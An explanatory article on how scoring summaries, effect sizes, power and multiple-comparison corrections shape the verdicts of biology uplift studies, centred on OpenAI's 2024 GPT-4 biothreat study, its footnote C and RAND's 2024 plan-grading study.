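# How scoring summaries and multiple-comparison corrections decide whether biology uplift studies report uplift

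## From graded plans to a finding of uplift

An uplift study is an experiment that measures uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with access to an AI model than with only other resources, usually the internet. Researchers have run such studies on software development, legal work and customer service. They have also studied biology, out of concern that AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. For biology, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, call the quantity of interest harmful capability uplift, meaning the extra harm a user could do with the model beyond what conventional tools already make possible.

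Researchers cannot ethically let participants carry out the dangerous work, so many of the biology studies assess only written plans. Participants write the plans, experts grade them, and the researchers compare the grades. The same grades can lead to different verdicts depending on how the researchers combine them and which statistical tests they apply. The dispute over OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) is about these choices. The paper reported no statistically significant uplift from GPT-4, a model long since superseded, but added in a footnote that total accuracy alone would have given a significant result.

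Developers act on these findings. OpenAI described its study as a possible "tripwire", a signal that a model calls for caution and further testing. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that after the model's improved results on the company's evaluations, Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic scientific training. If a study misses real uplift, a developer may release a model without safeguards it needs. A false alarm may lead the developer to add unnecessary safeguards, which block some legitimate work.

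### How a study produces its grades

Researchers recruit participants and assign them at random to groups, called arms. In the simplest design, one arm has the internet and the other has the internet plus the model. Random assignment makes the arms alike on average in everything else, such as knowledge of biology or patience with a long task, so if their results differ by more than chance would explain, the researchers can attribute the difference to the model. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies in biology and other fields. Of the 16 studies they discussed, 15 were randomised trials with at least two arms. The median study had 110 participants, and the smallest had fewer than 20.

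Studies need to restrict AI access in the internet-only arm, because AI tools are now easy to reach from any web search. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of laboratory work with 153 participants, used firewalls to block all known AI tools for that arm, including search engines' AI summaries.

In Anthropic's plan-writing trials, participants had up to two days to draft a plan. The model-assisted arm used a version of Claude without its safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the model could contribute. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), one trial had groups of eight to ten people, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

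Graders score each plan against a rubric, which lists what a good answer contains and how many points each element earns. Some rubrics also count critical failures, errors that would make the whole plan fail however good the rest of it was. Graders should be blind to which arm a plan came from, since a grader who expects the model to help may give its plans higher scores. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, recommend removing identifying information from the plans, shuffling their order and measuring how well graders agree with one another. Blind grading does not remove the effect of participants' own expectations. Participants know when they are using a chatbot, and Paskov and colleagues point out that part of any measured difference may therefore come from what people expect AI to do for them.

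### The choices between the grades and the verdict

When grading ends, the researchers have a table with a row for each participant and a column for each score. To get from there to a verdict they have to decide, roughly in this order:

1. How to combine stages. If the study divides the work into stages and grades each one, the researchers can analyse the stages separately or merge them into one overall score per participant.
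2. How to summarise the participants in an arm. They can take the average plan, the best plan, or the share of plans at or above a cut-off such as 8 out of 10.
3. Which differences to test, and with what statistical test.
4. How strict each test should be. This is the choice of alpha, explained below.
5. Whether to tighten alpha because there are many tests, for instance with the Bonferroni correction, which divides alpha by the number of tests.
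6. How large a difference has to be before it matters for safety.

People can reasonably disagree about all six choices, and a researcher who makes them after seeing the data may, in good faith, favour the options that give a more welcome result. Kelly and colleagues therefore want researchers to name a single primary outcome before the experiment begins and to report both analyses if they change it later.

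A very small example shows how much can hang on the summary alone. The grades below are invented.

| Plan | Arm | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Internet only | 5 |
| B | Internet only | 6 |
| C | Internet only | 7 |
| D | Internet plus model | 2 |
| E | Internet plus model | 4 |
| F | Internet plus model | 9 |

The internet-only plans average 6 and the model-assisted plans average 5, so on the average the model seems to have done harm to people's work. Now count the plans that scored 8 or more. The internet-only arm has none and the model arm has one out of three, which looks like uplift. Both calculations are correct. The average describes how the typical participant did, while the count describes how often someone produced a plan good enough to worry about, and a person whose concern is a single capable attacker might well prefer the count. (With three people in each arm, neither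 gap is evidence of much.)

The choice of summary also matters with real grades, though the effect is milder. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic reported a protocol-writing trial with 18 possible critical failures per protocol. The 12 participants who used the new model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. But the best protocol in each arm had two, so comparing only the best protocols would show no difference.

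### Measuring a difference and allowing for chance

In a larger invented study, each arm has 25 people, and each person gets one overall score out of 10. The internet-only arm averages 5 and the model arm averages 6, so the mean difference is 1 point.

Whether 1 point is a lot depends on how much individual scores vary, which the standard deviation measures. To calculate it, we take each score's distance from the average of its arm, square the distances, add them up, divide by one less than the number of scores, and take the square root. For plans A, B and C in the table, the distances are −1, 0 and 1, the squares add up to 2, and the standard deviation is 1. For plans D, E and F, whose scores are more scattered, it is about 3.6.

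Suppose the standard deviation in both arms of the larger study is 2 points. The standardised effect size is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation, here 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. Readers can use it to compare studies that grade on different scales. For example, a gain of 5 points on a 100-point rubric, where scores have a standard deviation of 10, is also an effect of 0.5.

Even if the model were useless, the two arms would rarely have identical averages, because one would by chance get a few stronger participants. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the model had no effect. People often misread it as the probability that the model has no effect. With 25 people per arm and a standard deviation of 2, chance alone would make the mean difference vary across repetitions of the study with a standard deviation of 2 × √(1/25 + 1/25), or about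 0.57 points. The observed difference of 1 point is 1.77 times that. A t-test, the usual test for comparing two averages, converts this ratio into a p-value.

The invented study's result has two possible p-values, depending on the test. A two-sided test counts large differences whether the model helped or hindered, and gives p = 0.083. A one-sided test counts only differences in the model's favour and gives half that, p = 0.042. Researchers commonly set alpha, the p-value below which they call a result statistically significant, at 0.05. The study's uplift is therefore significant with a one-sided test but not with a two-sided one. A one-sided test is defensible when only improvement matters for safety, provided the researchers chose it in advance.

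Most published p-values are further from the significance threshold. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 5.2% of participants with AI models completed the laboratory workflow, against 6.6% with the internet alone. The p-value was 0.759, which means a gap at least this large would be common if the models made no difference.

A false positive is a significant result for a model that gives no uplift. Alpha sets how often this happens, and at 0.05 it happens in one test in 20. A researcher who ran 20 tests on a useless model would therefore expect one false positive, which is why researchers correct alpha when they run many tests. A false negative is a failure to find uplift that exists. How often this happens depends on power, the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists.

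Suppose the model in the invented study truly adds 1 point. With a one-sided test at 0.05, the study has a power of about 54%, so it would miss the uplift nearly as often as it found it. Kelly and colleagues recommend an alpha of 0.005 for novel claims about AI's effects. That would cut false positives to one in 200, but this study's power would fall to about 19%. Reducing both errors at once requires recruiting more people or measuring their performance more precisely. Since a reader cannot interpret a negative result without knowing the study's power, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, advises that reports make clear what an uplift study does and does not have enough power to detect.

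A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value because it gives a range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. In the invented study, the interval runs from about −0.1 to 2.1 points. It includes zero, which matches the result of the two-sided test, but it also includes 2 points, a gain of 40% over the internet-only average. So it is fair to describe the result as "no significant uplift" but not as "no uplift".

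Vaccaro and colleagues express uplift as performance with the model divided by performance without it, and list this ratio for several public studies. In Anthropic's 2025 plan-writing trials, Claude Opus 4 had a statistically significant ratio of 2.5. Claude Sonnet 4 had a ratio of 1.7, which means scores were 70% higher with the model, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. With 5,000 people in each arm, a gain of a tenth of a point on the invented 10-point scale would be significant, though probably too small for anyone to care about. Significance concerns only whether a difference is distinguishable from zero, so researchers need to judge separately what size of effect matters in practice, and Kelly and colleagues ask them to do this before the analysis. Anthropic had a similar threshold for the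 Claude Mythos Preview trial, though it applied to the quality of the protocols and not to the size of the uplift. The company would have considered the result notable if the model-assisted participants had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures. They averaged 4.3, which was significantly better than the internet-only arm but still well above the threshold.

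## What OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 measured and reported

OpenAI published its study on 31 January 2024, when GPT-4 was its most capable model. The study tested whether people with GPT-4 could find more information about creating a known biological threat than people with only the internet. It involved no laboratory work, and OpenAI did not test whether the model could help design new threats.

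### Participants, models and tasks

The study's two cohorts were 50 biology experts with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomised within each cohort, so 25 experts and 25 students had GPT-4 and the other 25 in each cohort did not. The students, whose median age was 25, were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, so the company declined to draw strong conclusions from them about undergraduates in general.

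The two cohorts used different versions of GPT-4. Experts in the model arm had a research-only version that answered dangerous questions directly, while students had the standard version, which refused some of them. OpenAI limited the research-only version to vetted experts, who worked at a secure site without their phones. OpenAI later searched the conversations for refusal phrases and found them in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. Students also spent a fair amount of time trying to get around the safeguards.

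This does not affect the comparison of arms within a cohort, but it makes the two cohorts hard to compare. If experts gained more from GPT-4 than students did, the reason may be that they knew what to ask, or that their model did not refuse. OpenAI removed this problem in a follow-up study of GPT-4o. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), it randomly assigned both experts and novices to one of three arms: the internet, GPT-4o, or a research-only GPT-4o that did not refuse.

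Gryphon Scientific, a firm of biosecurity specialists, wrote five tasks for the GPT-4 study, one for each stage of threat creation: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Every participant did all five, in random order, so that practice would not favour the later stages. For security reasons each task concerned a different biological agent and process, and nobody could string the answers together into one working plan. A participant's overall score in this study is therefore a total over five unrelated answers and not a grade for a single plan from start to finish. (Matthew Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes the experiment as using just one threat scenario, which does not match OpenAI's account.)

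Participants worked alone in supervised sessions of up to five hours. The median expert took 3.03 hours and the median student 3.16, and two of the 100 participants failed to finish in time. GPT-4 had no browsing or data-analysis tools.

OpenAI barred participants in the internet-only arm from using any generative AI, including the AI features of search engines, under threat of disqualification. Participants in the model arm could choose whether to use GPT-4. Some never did, while others relied on it entirely and submitted no web pages. The study therefore measured the effect of having access to GPT-4, which may be smaller than the effect of using it well. OpenAI defends this as realistic because an attacker might also wrongly dismiss the model as a tool.

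### How the graders scored an answer

OpenAI compared the arms on five metrics. Three of them were expert grades on a scale of 1 to 10:

- Accuracy measured whether an answer included all the key steps of the task. A 10 meant that the participant had completed it successfully.
- Completeness measured whether the answer included the practical details needed to carry out those steps.
- Innovation measured whether the participant had found a new approach to the task.

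The other two metrics were the time taken and the participant's own rating of the task's difficulty, also from 1 to 10.

Gryphon Scientific wrote a separate rubric for each task and metric. One of its experts, who had a PhD in virology and more than a decade of experience in assessing biological threats, scored the answers. A second expert confirmed the scores, and OpenAI also checked them with an automated grader. The human graders were not told whether an answer came from the model arm, but model-assisted answers tended to be longer, so the graders may have recognized some of them. Confirming existing scores is also a weaker check than scoring independently, because the second expert starts from the first one's number. OpenAI does not report how often the graders disagreed, which Kelly and colleagues ask researchers to measure.

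A participant who missed an early step in one section of a rubric got no accuracy points for the later steps in that section, even if those were correct. Suppose a section lists ten steps in order, each worth one point. Someone who misses only the third step scores 2, the same as someone who gets only the first two steps right. With additive scoring, the first person would have scored 9.

OpenAI adopted the rule on the grounds that failure at a basic step would prevent success at every later step. That makes sense if the score is meant to predict whether a plan would work. It is less suitable for measuring how much someone has found out, and Walsh points out that a person with one early error gets nearly the same score as a person who found nothing correct. Because a single omission can lose most of the points in a section, people with similar knowledge can also end up with very different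 scores. This raises the standard deviation and makes a real difference between two small arms harder to detect. The rule can also increase the measured difference, since a model that only stopped people from forgetting early steps could raise their scores a great deal.

### The mean differences

The table gives the model arm's result compared with the internet-only arm's, averaged over the five tasks.

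| Metric | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 points higher | 0.25 points higher |
| Completeness | 0.82 points higher | 0.41 points higher |
| Innovation | No clear change, low scores in both arms | No clear change, low scores in both arms |
| Time taken | No evidence of a saving | No evidence of a saving |
| Self-rated difficulty | No significant difference | No significant difference |

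OpenAI found higher average accuracy with GPT-4 on almost every task in both cohorts. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who criticised the study soon after it came out, quotes a colleague who counted higher accuracy with GPT-4 in nine of ten comparisons. On magnification and formulation, students with GPT-4 did about as well as experts with only the internet.

The completeness result is harder to interpret because a participant can paste in a language model's long answer, with many relevant details. Someone searching the web may find the same details and think them important, but not write them all down. OpenAI raises this possibility and says it cannot tell whether participants who used the model knew more or only wrote more down.

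On innovation, participants may have had no reason to look for new approaches when well-known ones would do. GPT-4 also didn't make people faster, with each task taking roughly 20 to 30 minutes on average. It replaced some searching, as participants with the model opened fewer web pages per question.

OpenAI expressed more concern about these results in its discussion than in its summary. It wrote that none of them was statistically significant, but that access to the research-only GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats". It added that it did not know whether an increase of this size was meaningful in practice.

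### The tests and footnote C

According to the paper's appendix, OpenAI ran a one-sided t-test for each combination of five metrics, five tasks and two cohorts, for a total of 50 tests. None of the differences was significant at the Bonferroni-corrected alpha.

OpenAI does not state the number by which it divided alpha, so readers cannot tell what p-value threshold the results missed, or by how much. The threshold would have been 0.001 (0.05 ÷ 50) if OpenAI counted all 50 tests as one family, but 0.01 (0.05 ÷ 5) if it counted only the five accuracy tests within one cohort.

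OpenAI also repeated the analysis with the Mann-Whitney U-test, which compares the order of the scores and ignores their exact size. The test pairs every participant in one arm with every participant in the other and counts how often the participant from the first arm scored higher, with a tie counting as half. In the previous section's invented example, the internet-only plans scored 5, 6 and 7, and the model-assisted plans scored 2, 4 and 9. The plan with a 9 beats all three internet-only plans and the other two model-assisted plans beat none, so the model arm wins three of the nine pairs. If the model made no difference, it would win 4.5 on average. The test then calculates how unusual the count would be by chance.

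In this example, the best plan wins the same three pairs whether it scored 8, 9 or 10, so a few extreme scores affect the result much less than they would affect an average. This is useful for grades on a short scale, especially these accuracy grades, which one missed step could lower sharply. The t-test assumes that the averages roughly follow a bell curve, which is reasonable to check with 25 people per arm and uneven scores. OpenAI got the same results with both tests, so the choice between them does not explain the lack of significance. However, if OpenAI held both sets of p-values to the same strict alpha, as its description suggests, this check does not test the effect of the correction.

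OpenAI writes in the main text that the students' and experts' average gains in accuracy "were not statistically significant". In footnote C to that sentence, it adds that "if we only assessed total accuracy, and therefore did not adjust for multiple comparisons", then "this difference would be statistically significant".

The main text refers to two differences and the footnote to only one, so it is unclear whether OpenAI meant the experts, the students or all 100 participants together. OpenAI doesn't define "total accuracy", which is presumably the sum of a participant's five accuracy scores. It also doesn't give the p-value, so the result could have been just under 0.05 or far below it.

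The paper's text also contains no standard deviations for the accuracy and completeness scores. Marcus complained that OpenAI had reported neither the p-value nor the test it used. The p-value is missing, but the appendix does name the tests. OpenAI says its raw data are in the appendix, but nobody appears to have published a reanalysis, and no standard deviations or p-values for the average scores seem to have appeared elsewhere. Marcus worked from the published charts and tables. He mainly argued that OpenAI should not have applied the correction, because the study had one obvious hypothesis.

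The footnote allows a rough estimate of what is missing, if it refers to the experts and OpenAI used a one-sided t-test with an alpha of 0.05. With 25 people per arm, such a test is significant when the difference is at least 1.68 times its standard error, which is how much the difference would typically vary by chance if the study were repeated. For a difference of 0.88 points to be significant, the standard error can be at most 0.88 ÷ 1.68, or about 0.52 points. Dividing this by √(1/25 + 1/25) gives a maximum standard deviation of about 1.9 points for the experts' average accuracy. The standardised effect size was then at least 0.47, close to the 0.5 of the invented study in the previous section.

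The same calculation suggests that the footnote is unlikely to be about the students alone. Their gain of 0.25 would be significant only if their standard deviation were no more than about 0.5 points, a very narrow spread on a ten-point scale. If OpenAI pooled all 100 participants, the average gain would be about 0.57, and it would be significant with a standard deviation of up to 1.7, which is quite possible. So the footnote is probably about either the experts or all participants, but the published numbers are not enough to determine which.

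### How the finding reached the press

At the top of its paper, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 "provides at most a mild uplift in biological threat creation accuracy". It added in the next sentence that the uplift was "not large enough to be conclusive". The company's Twitter post, which Silicon Republic reproduced, left out that caveat and called current models "at most, mildly useful for this kind of misuse".

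"At most" implies an upper limit, and the study gave little support for one. If the experts' standard deviation was 1.9 points, the 95% confidence interval for their gain in accuracy would run from about −0.2 to 1.9 points. The upper end is more than twice the gain OpenAI measured. A smaller standard deviation would narrow the interval but also strengthen the evidence of some uplift.

The first headlines stayed fairly close to OpenAI's wording. On the day of publication, Bloomberg ran *OpenAI says GPT-4 poses little risk of helping create bioweapons*, which included the statement that the uplift was not conclusive. Semafor published Anders (2024), *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, a day later. Other outlets treated the failure to find significant uplift as a finding of no uplift. Quartz reported that GPT-4 "doesn't pose a risk of helping people create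 biological threats". A DeepLearning.AI newsletter item, *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, called the model "no more risky than online search", although it also described GPT-4 as slightly more helpful than the web.

Some news reports also got the numbers or the design wrong. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Probably Won’t Make a Bioweapon* described the experts' 0.88-point gain as an "8.8% increase in accuracy". But 0.88 is 8.8% of the ten-point scale, and the percentage increase depends on the internet-only arm's average score. If that average were 5, a gain of 0.88 would be an increase of nearly 18%. VentureBeat wrote that GPT-4 had not significantly improved performance except for a slight increase in the students' accuracy, but the experts gained more than three times as much as the students, and OpenAI reported neither gain as significant.

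Bloomberg and Gizmodo both implied that everyone in the model arm had the unrestricted GPT-4. The students used a model that sometimes refused to help, so a reader of either article would mistake their 0.25-point gain for the most that GPT-4 could do for people with little training. The Decoder's *OpenAI explores how good GPT-4 is at creating bioweapons* got this right and gave all four average gains correctly, but it did not mention footnote C.

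The Verge quoted the footnote in full in *OpenAI says there’s only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons* and argued that OpenAI's study seemed to downplay the model's strength. It also reported that GPT-4 had given all participants a significant advantage in total accuracy, which is a possible reading of the footnote but not something OpenAI wrote. In March 2024, Walsh described the study's reception as mixed and wrote that the public criticism centered on the correction for multiple comparisons.

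Later reviews usually cite the study as a single negative result. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) lists it under "no statistically significant uplift", alongside a study by the research organisation RAND with the same finding. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites it for "at most a mild, non-significant uplift".

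## Scoring each stage separately or combining them into one score

OpenAI divided its study into five tasks both to let graders use objective rubrics and to see which stages GPT-4 helped with. In its main analysis, it tested each stage separately and found no significant differences, but in footnote C it added up the accuracy scores and found a significant difference. These results are compatible because adding up scores reduces the effect of chance, regardless of whether alpha is corrected for the number of tests.

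### Why an overall score is more precise

A participant's score on one stage depends partly on luck, such as whether they happened to open a useful web page. Over five stages, some of the good and bad luck cancels out, so people's average scores differ less than their scores on any one stage. If the model helps at every stage, averaging reduces this spread without reducing the gain.

How far the spread shrinks depends on the correlation between stages, written r. A correlation of 0 means that doing well on one stage is no guide to doing well on another, and a correlation of 1 means that the scores rise and fall together perfectly. Real scores usually fall in between, because people who know more biology tend to do better throughout. For k stages with equal variance (the square of the standard deviation) and the same correlation between every pair, the formula is:

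variance of the average = single-stage variance × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The formula follows from the variance of the sum of the five stage scores, which is made up of five variances, one for each stage, and 20 covariances, one for each ordered pair of different stages. If each stage has a variance of 1, each covariance equals r, so the variance of the sum is 5 + 20r. The average is the sum divided by five, so its variance is (5 + 20r)/25, which simplifies to (1 + 4r)/5.

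In an invented study with 25 people per arm and five stages, the model arm scores 0.5 standard deviations higher on every stage. The difference divided by its standard error, called t, is 1.77 for each stage, as in the earlier example with one score per person. The one-sided p-value is 0.042, which is barely significant for a single test, and none of the five stages would be significant once the researcher corrected alpha for five tests.

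If r is 0.3, averaging the stages reduces the variance to (1 + 4 × 0.3)/5 = 0.44 and the standard deviation to 0.66. A gain of 0.5 is then 0.75 standard deviations of the overall score, so t rises to 2.67 and the one-sided p-value falls to about 0.005. The researchers would have needed 57 people per arm to get the same t from a single stage.

If r is 0.8, the stages provide much the same information about who is a strong participant. The variance falls only to 0.84, t is 1.93 and p is about 0.03. Adding more stages soon helps little, because the variance of the average cannot fall below r times the single-stage variance. With r = 0.3, ten stages would lower it only from 0.44 to 0.37.

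OpenAI's paper gives no correlations between stages, but the formula helps to explain footnote C. Suppose the footnote is about the experts and their total accuracy was barely significant (t = 1.68). If r was 0.3, a typical stage would have had a t of about 1.1 and a one-sided p-value of about 0.14, so the stage tests would usually have missed significance even without a correction. If total accuracy was far more significant, the correction mattered more.

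Correlation between tasks also weakens an argument by Marcus. He noted that on each of the five tasks, more experts with GPT-4 than without it reached a high accuracy score, and he compared this to five coins all landing tails, which happens one time in 32. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so if a few stronger experts happened to land in the GPT-4 arm, that arm would tend to lead on every task. If scores on different tasks correlate at r = 0.3, the arm with a useless model would have the higher average score on all five tasks about one time in ten.

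### When the model helps at only some stages

Averaging works well when the help is spread across the stages. If the model raises one stage by 0.5 standard deviations and does nothing for the other four, the average rises by only 0.1. With r = 0.3, the overall score then has a t of 0.53 (p of about 0.30), while the improved stage has a t of 1.77. The overall score is the stronger test only if at least four of the five stages improve by 0.5 standard deviations when r = 0.3, or all five when r = 0.8.

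An average score can completely hide a gain at one stage if the model makes people equally worse at another. For someone deciding on safeguards, this differs from a model that changed nothing, because a group with its own expertise at the second stage could use the model only for the first.

Researchers also have to decide how much each stage counts. Marcus quotes a colleague who expected a weighted sum of the five accuracy measures to show a "massively significant" effect but proposed no weights. Even a plain sum gives more weight to stages whose scores vary more. If scores range from 1 to 10 on one stage and from 4 to 6 on another, the first will largely determine who has a high total. Researchers can prevent this by dividing each stage's scores by their standard deviation before adding them. They may prefer to give more weight to a stage that experts consider a bottleneck, but they need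 to fix that weight before they see the results. Otherwise, they can pick weights that favour the answer they want.

Some recent papers assess the parts separately. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes criteria for uplift with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that require evaluators to test for and detect material uplift across key elements of the threat chain. A large gain on one element could raise an average without meeting that requirement. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices using models newer than GPT-4 on eight benchmarks, for up to 13 hours, and found substantial uplift. Novices with a model did better than experts on several of the benchmarks, and an overall average could not have shown which ones.

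### When one failure ruins the plan

In an average, a point gained at one stage makes up for a point lost at another. That is reasonable if the score is meant to measure how much someone knows. It is a poor description of a plan in which every stage must work. Three other summaries take more account of the weak stages:

- The minimum is the lowest stage score.
- The product multiplies the stage scores together.
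- The geometric mean is the kth root of the product of k scores. With two scores it is the square root of their product.

The invented plans below show how they differ. Plans G and H use a scale from 1 to 10. Plan I is the same as H except that its graders can also give a zero.

| Plan | Stage scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6 | 7,776 |
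| H | 10, 10, 10, 10, 1 | 8.2 | 6.3 | 1 | 10,000 |
| I | 10, 10, 10, 10, 0 | 8.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Plan H fails completely at its last stage, yet the geometric mean still places it above plan G, which is mediocre but consistent. People often choose a geometric mean because it penalises uneven scores, but the penalty is mild with five stages and a scale that starts at 1. When the scale starts at 0, as for plan I, a single complete failure makes the geometric mean 0, whatever the other scores are. The product of the stage scores always ranks plans in the same order as the geometric mean, but it spreads the high scores much further apart, so a few excellent plans can dominate an arm's average.

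Using each participant's minimum stage score penalizes failure at any one stage most strictly, but it discards the information in the other scores. In the invented study with r = 0.3 and an equal gain at every stage, comparing minimums would typically give a t of about 2.3 if the scores follow a bell curve, compared with 2.67 for the average. The minimum also does not change if the model improves only the stages at which people were already strong.

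When each stage is scored as a pass or a fail, the minimum, the product and the geometric mean are all 1 if every stage passes and 0 otherwise. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this rule for one of its biology tests, in which the model works alone. An attempt counts only if it passes all four automatic checks, so passing three of them would score 0, while an average would give 0.75. Another test covers a different stage, and its score is the average of grades from 0 to 1 that three language models give each attempt. Beam scored 82.1% on the first test and 27.9% on the second. Reflection AI reports the two results separately because the stages and the scoring methods differ.

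An all-or-nothing outcome can also make a small, consistent gain look large. Suppose a project has five steps, and a person has an independent 60% chance of succeeding at each. The chance of completing all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If a model raises each chance to 70%, the average success rate per step rises by ten percentage points, but the chance of completing the project more than doubles, to about 17%.

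The drawback of requiring success at every stage is that few people achieve it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, fewer than 7% of participants in either arm completed the laboratory workflow, so that outcome gives little information about how far the others got. The same trial scored participants' earlier experience by adding five ratings from 0 to 6, for a total out of 30. A sum suits that purpose because someone can be fairly experienced overall without having tried one of the techniques.

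OpenAI's scoring combined two approaches. Within a task, participants got no credit for steps that came after a missed early step. Across tasks, total accuracy let a good answer on one stage offset a bad one on another. This difference is partly justified because the five answers did not form a single plan, so their minimum or product would have had no clear meaning. Total accuracy is a sensible measure of how well someone found information, but it cannot show whether GPT-4 would have made a complete plan more likely to work.

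### RAND's study of complete plans

RAND graded complete plans in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, January 2024). The study tested two unnamed language models, called A and B, which were available in the summer of 2023 and are now obsolete.

The main experiment had 12 teams of three people, each playing a group of attackers in one of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had model A, and one also had model B. The researchers recommended that each team include a strategist, someone with a background in biology and someone with experience of language models. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, with at most 80 hours of work per person. Three more teams with different backgrounds worked on the third scenario, but the researchers left them out of the main comparison.

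Eight adjudicators graded the plans, four for biological feasibility and four for operational feasibility, on a scale from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They first scored the plans on their own and then met for two days. For each plan, the person with the lowest score explained it first, followed by the person with the highest. After the discussion, everyone submitted a final score. Mouton and colleagues report that the adjudicators mostly agreed from the start and that their scores fell by more than half a point on average.

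The variance formula applies to graders as well as stages. Averaging four adjudicators' scores cancels some of their individual errors. If the adjudicators discuss their scores, they can correct one another's mistakes, but their scores also become more alike, so averaging cancels less of the remaining error.

Mouton and colleagues combined the two kinds of feasibility into a viability score, which is their geometric mean. They wanted the score to reflect the need for both and to avoid rewarding an impressive operation built on unrealistic biology. In their example, a plan that scores 3 on both has a viability of 3.0 and is more concerning than a plan that scores 5 on one and 1 on the other, which has a viability of 2.2. Each plan has an arithmetic mean of 3.

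The table shows the average scores of the 12 main teams, with the difference from the internet-only teams in brackets.

| Score | Internet only | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological feasibility | 4.13 | 3.63 (−0.50, p = 0.68) | 3.13 (−1.00, p = 0.22) |
| Operational feasibility | 3.06 | 3.94 (+0.88, p = 0.14) | 2.81 (−0.25, p = 0.56) |
| Viability | 3.52 | 3.64 (+0.12, p = 0.87) | 2.96 (−0.56, p = 0.25) |

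Across both models, viability was 0.22 points lower than with the internet alone (p = 0.64). *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* cites this p-value and describes the study as having 15 teams, but the p-value covers only the main 12. With so few teams, the study could detect only large differences.

Model A's viability score is almost the same as the internet-only score, but its two components moved in opposite directions. Teams with model A wrote plans that were less feasible biologically but more feasible operationally. Either change could be due to chance, since each average is based on four plans. But the operational gain of 0.88 has the smallest p-value in the table, and a reader who saw only the viability scores would miss it. The table's p-values are two-sided, and a one-sided test like OpenAI's would give the operational gain a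 p-value of about 0.07.

Mouton and colleagues did not take this as evidence that model A helped with operations. They pointed out that testing two models on two kinds of feasibility gave four chances for a model to come out ahead, and this happened only once. They also found no conclusive evidence in the chat logs that the teams got their operational ideas from the model.

The model A team's plan in scenario 3 shows how the geometric mean penalizes uneven scores. The plan scored 1.25 for biology, the lowest of any plan in the study, and 4.50 for operations. Its viability score, the geometric mean of the two, was √(1.25 × 4.50) = 2.37. The arithmetic mean would have been 2.88 and the minimum 1.25. The internet-only plan for the same scenario scored 4.25 and 3.00, so the model A plan trails it by 0.75 points on the arithmetic mean, 1.20 on the geometric mean and 1.75 on the minimum. A heavy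 penalty for the low biology score seems right here, because the team based its operations on mistaken assumptions about the biology.

The component scores for all 12 plans are public, so it is possible to recalculate the main result with each summary:

| Summary | Internet only | Model A | Model B | Both models minus internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 3.59 | 3.78 | 2.97 | −0.22 |
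| Geometric mean | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 | −0.22 |
| Minimum | 2.94 | 3.13 | 2.75 | 0.00 |
| Product | 12.7 | 14.5 | 9.1 | −0.9 |

None of the four summaries shows uplift from the two models together, so RAND's negative result does not depend on its choice of the geometric mean. That choice matters a good deal for the scenario 3 plan, but in most plans the two scores were fairly close, so the summaries differ little.

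Mouton and colleagues suggest that future studies divide biology and operations into narrower criteria to make the test more sensitive. This would help if the grades were only loosely correlated and were combined into one score, because the combined score would be more precise. Testing each grade separately would raise the same multiple-comparison problem as OpenAI's five stages.

### Pooling OpenAI's experts and students

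OpenAI drew a less reassuring conclusion from its results than RAND did, and suggested several possible reasons for the difference. Its study had more participants, who worked alone and for much less time, and it used different tasks and a different rubric. Its experts also had access to the research-only GPT-4 but its students did not, which makes it harder to combine the two cohorts into one result.

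Pooling doubles the number of people per arm from 25 to 50, which reduces the standard error by a factor of √2 if scores vary equally in both cohorts. But it also lowers the average gain from the experts' 0.88 points to about 0.57, so t is about 9% lower than for the experts alone. Pooling would have raised t only if the students had gained more than about 0.36 points. So if footnote C does refer to all 100 participants, the experts' gain in total accuracy would probably have been significant by itself.

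A pooled analysis should still compare experts with experts and students with students, and average the two differences. Merging the cohorts into two large arms adds the gap between experts and students to the spread of scores. Suppose the standard deviation within each cohort is 1.6 points and experts score about 2 points higher than students. Averaging the two within-cohort differences gives a t of about 1.8, which is significant with a one-sided test, while merging the cohorts lowers it to about 1.5, which is not significant.

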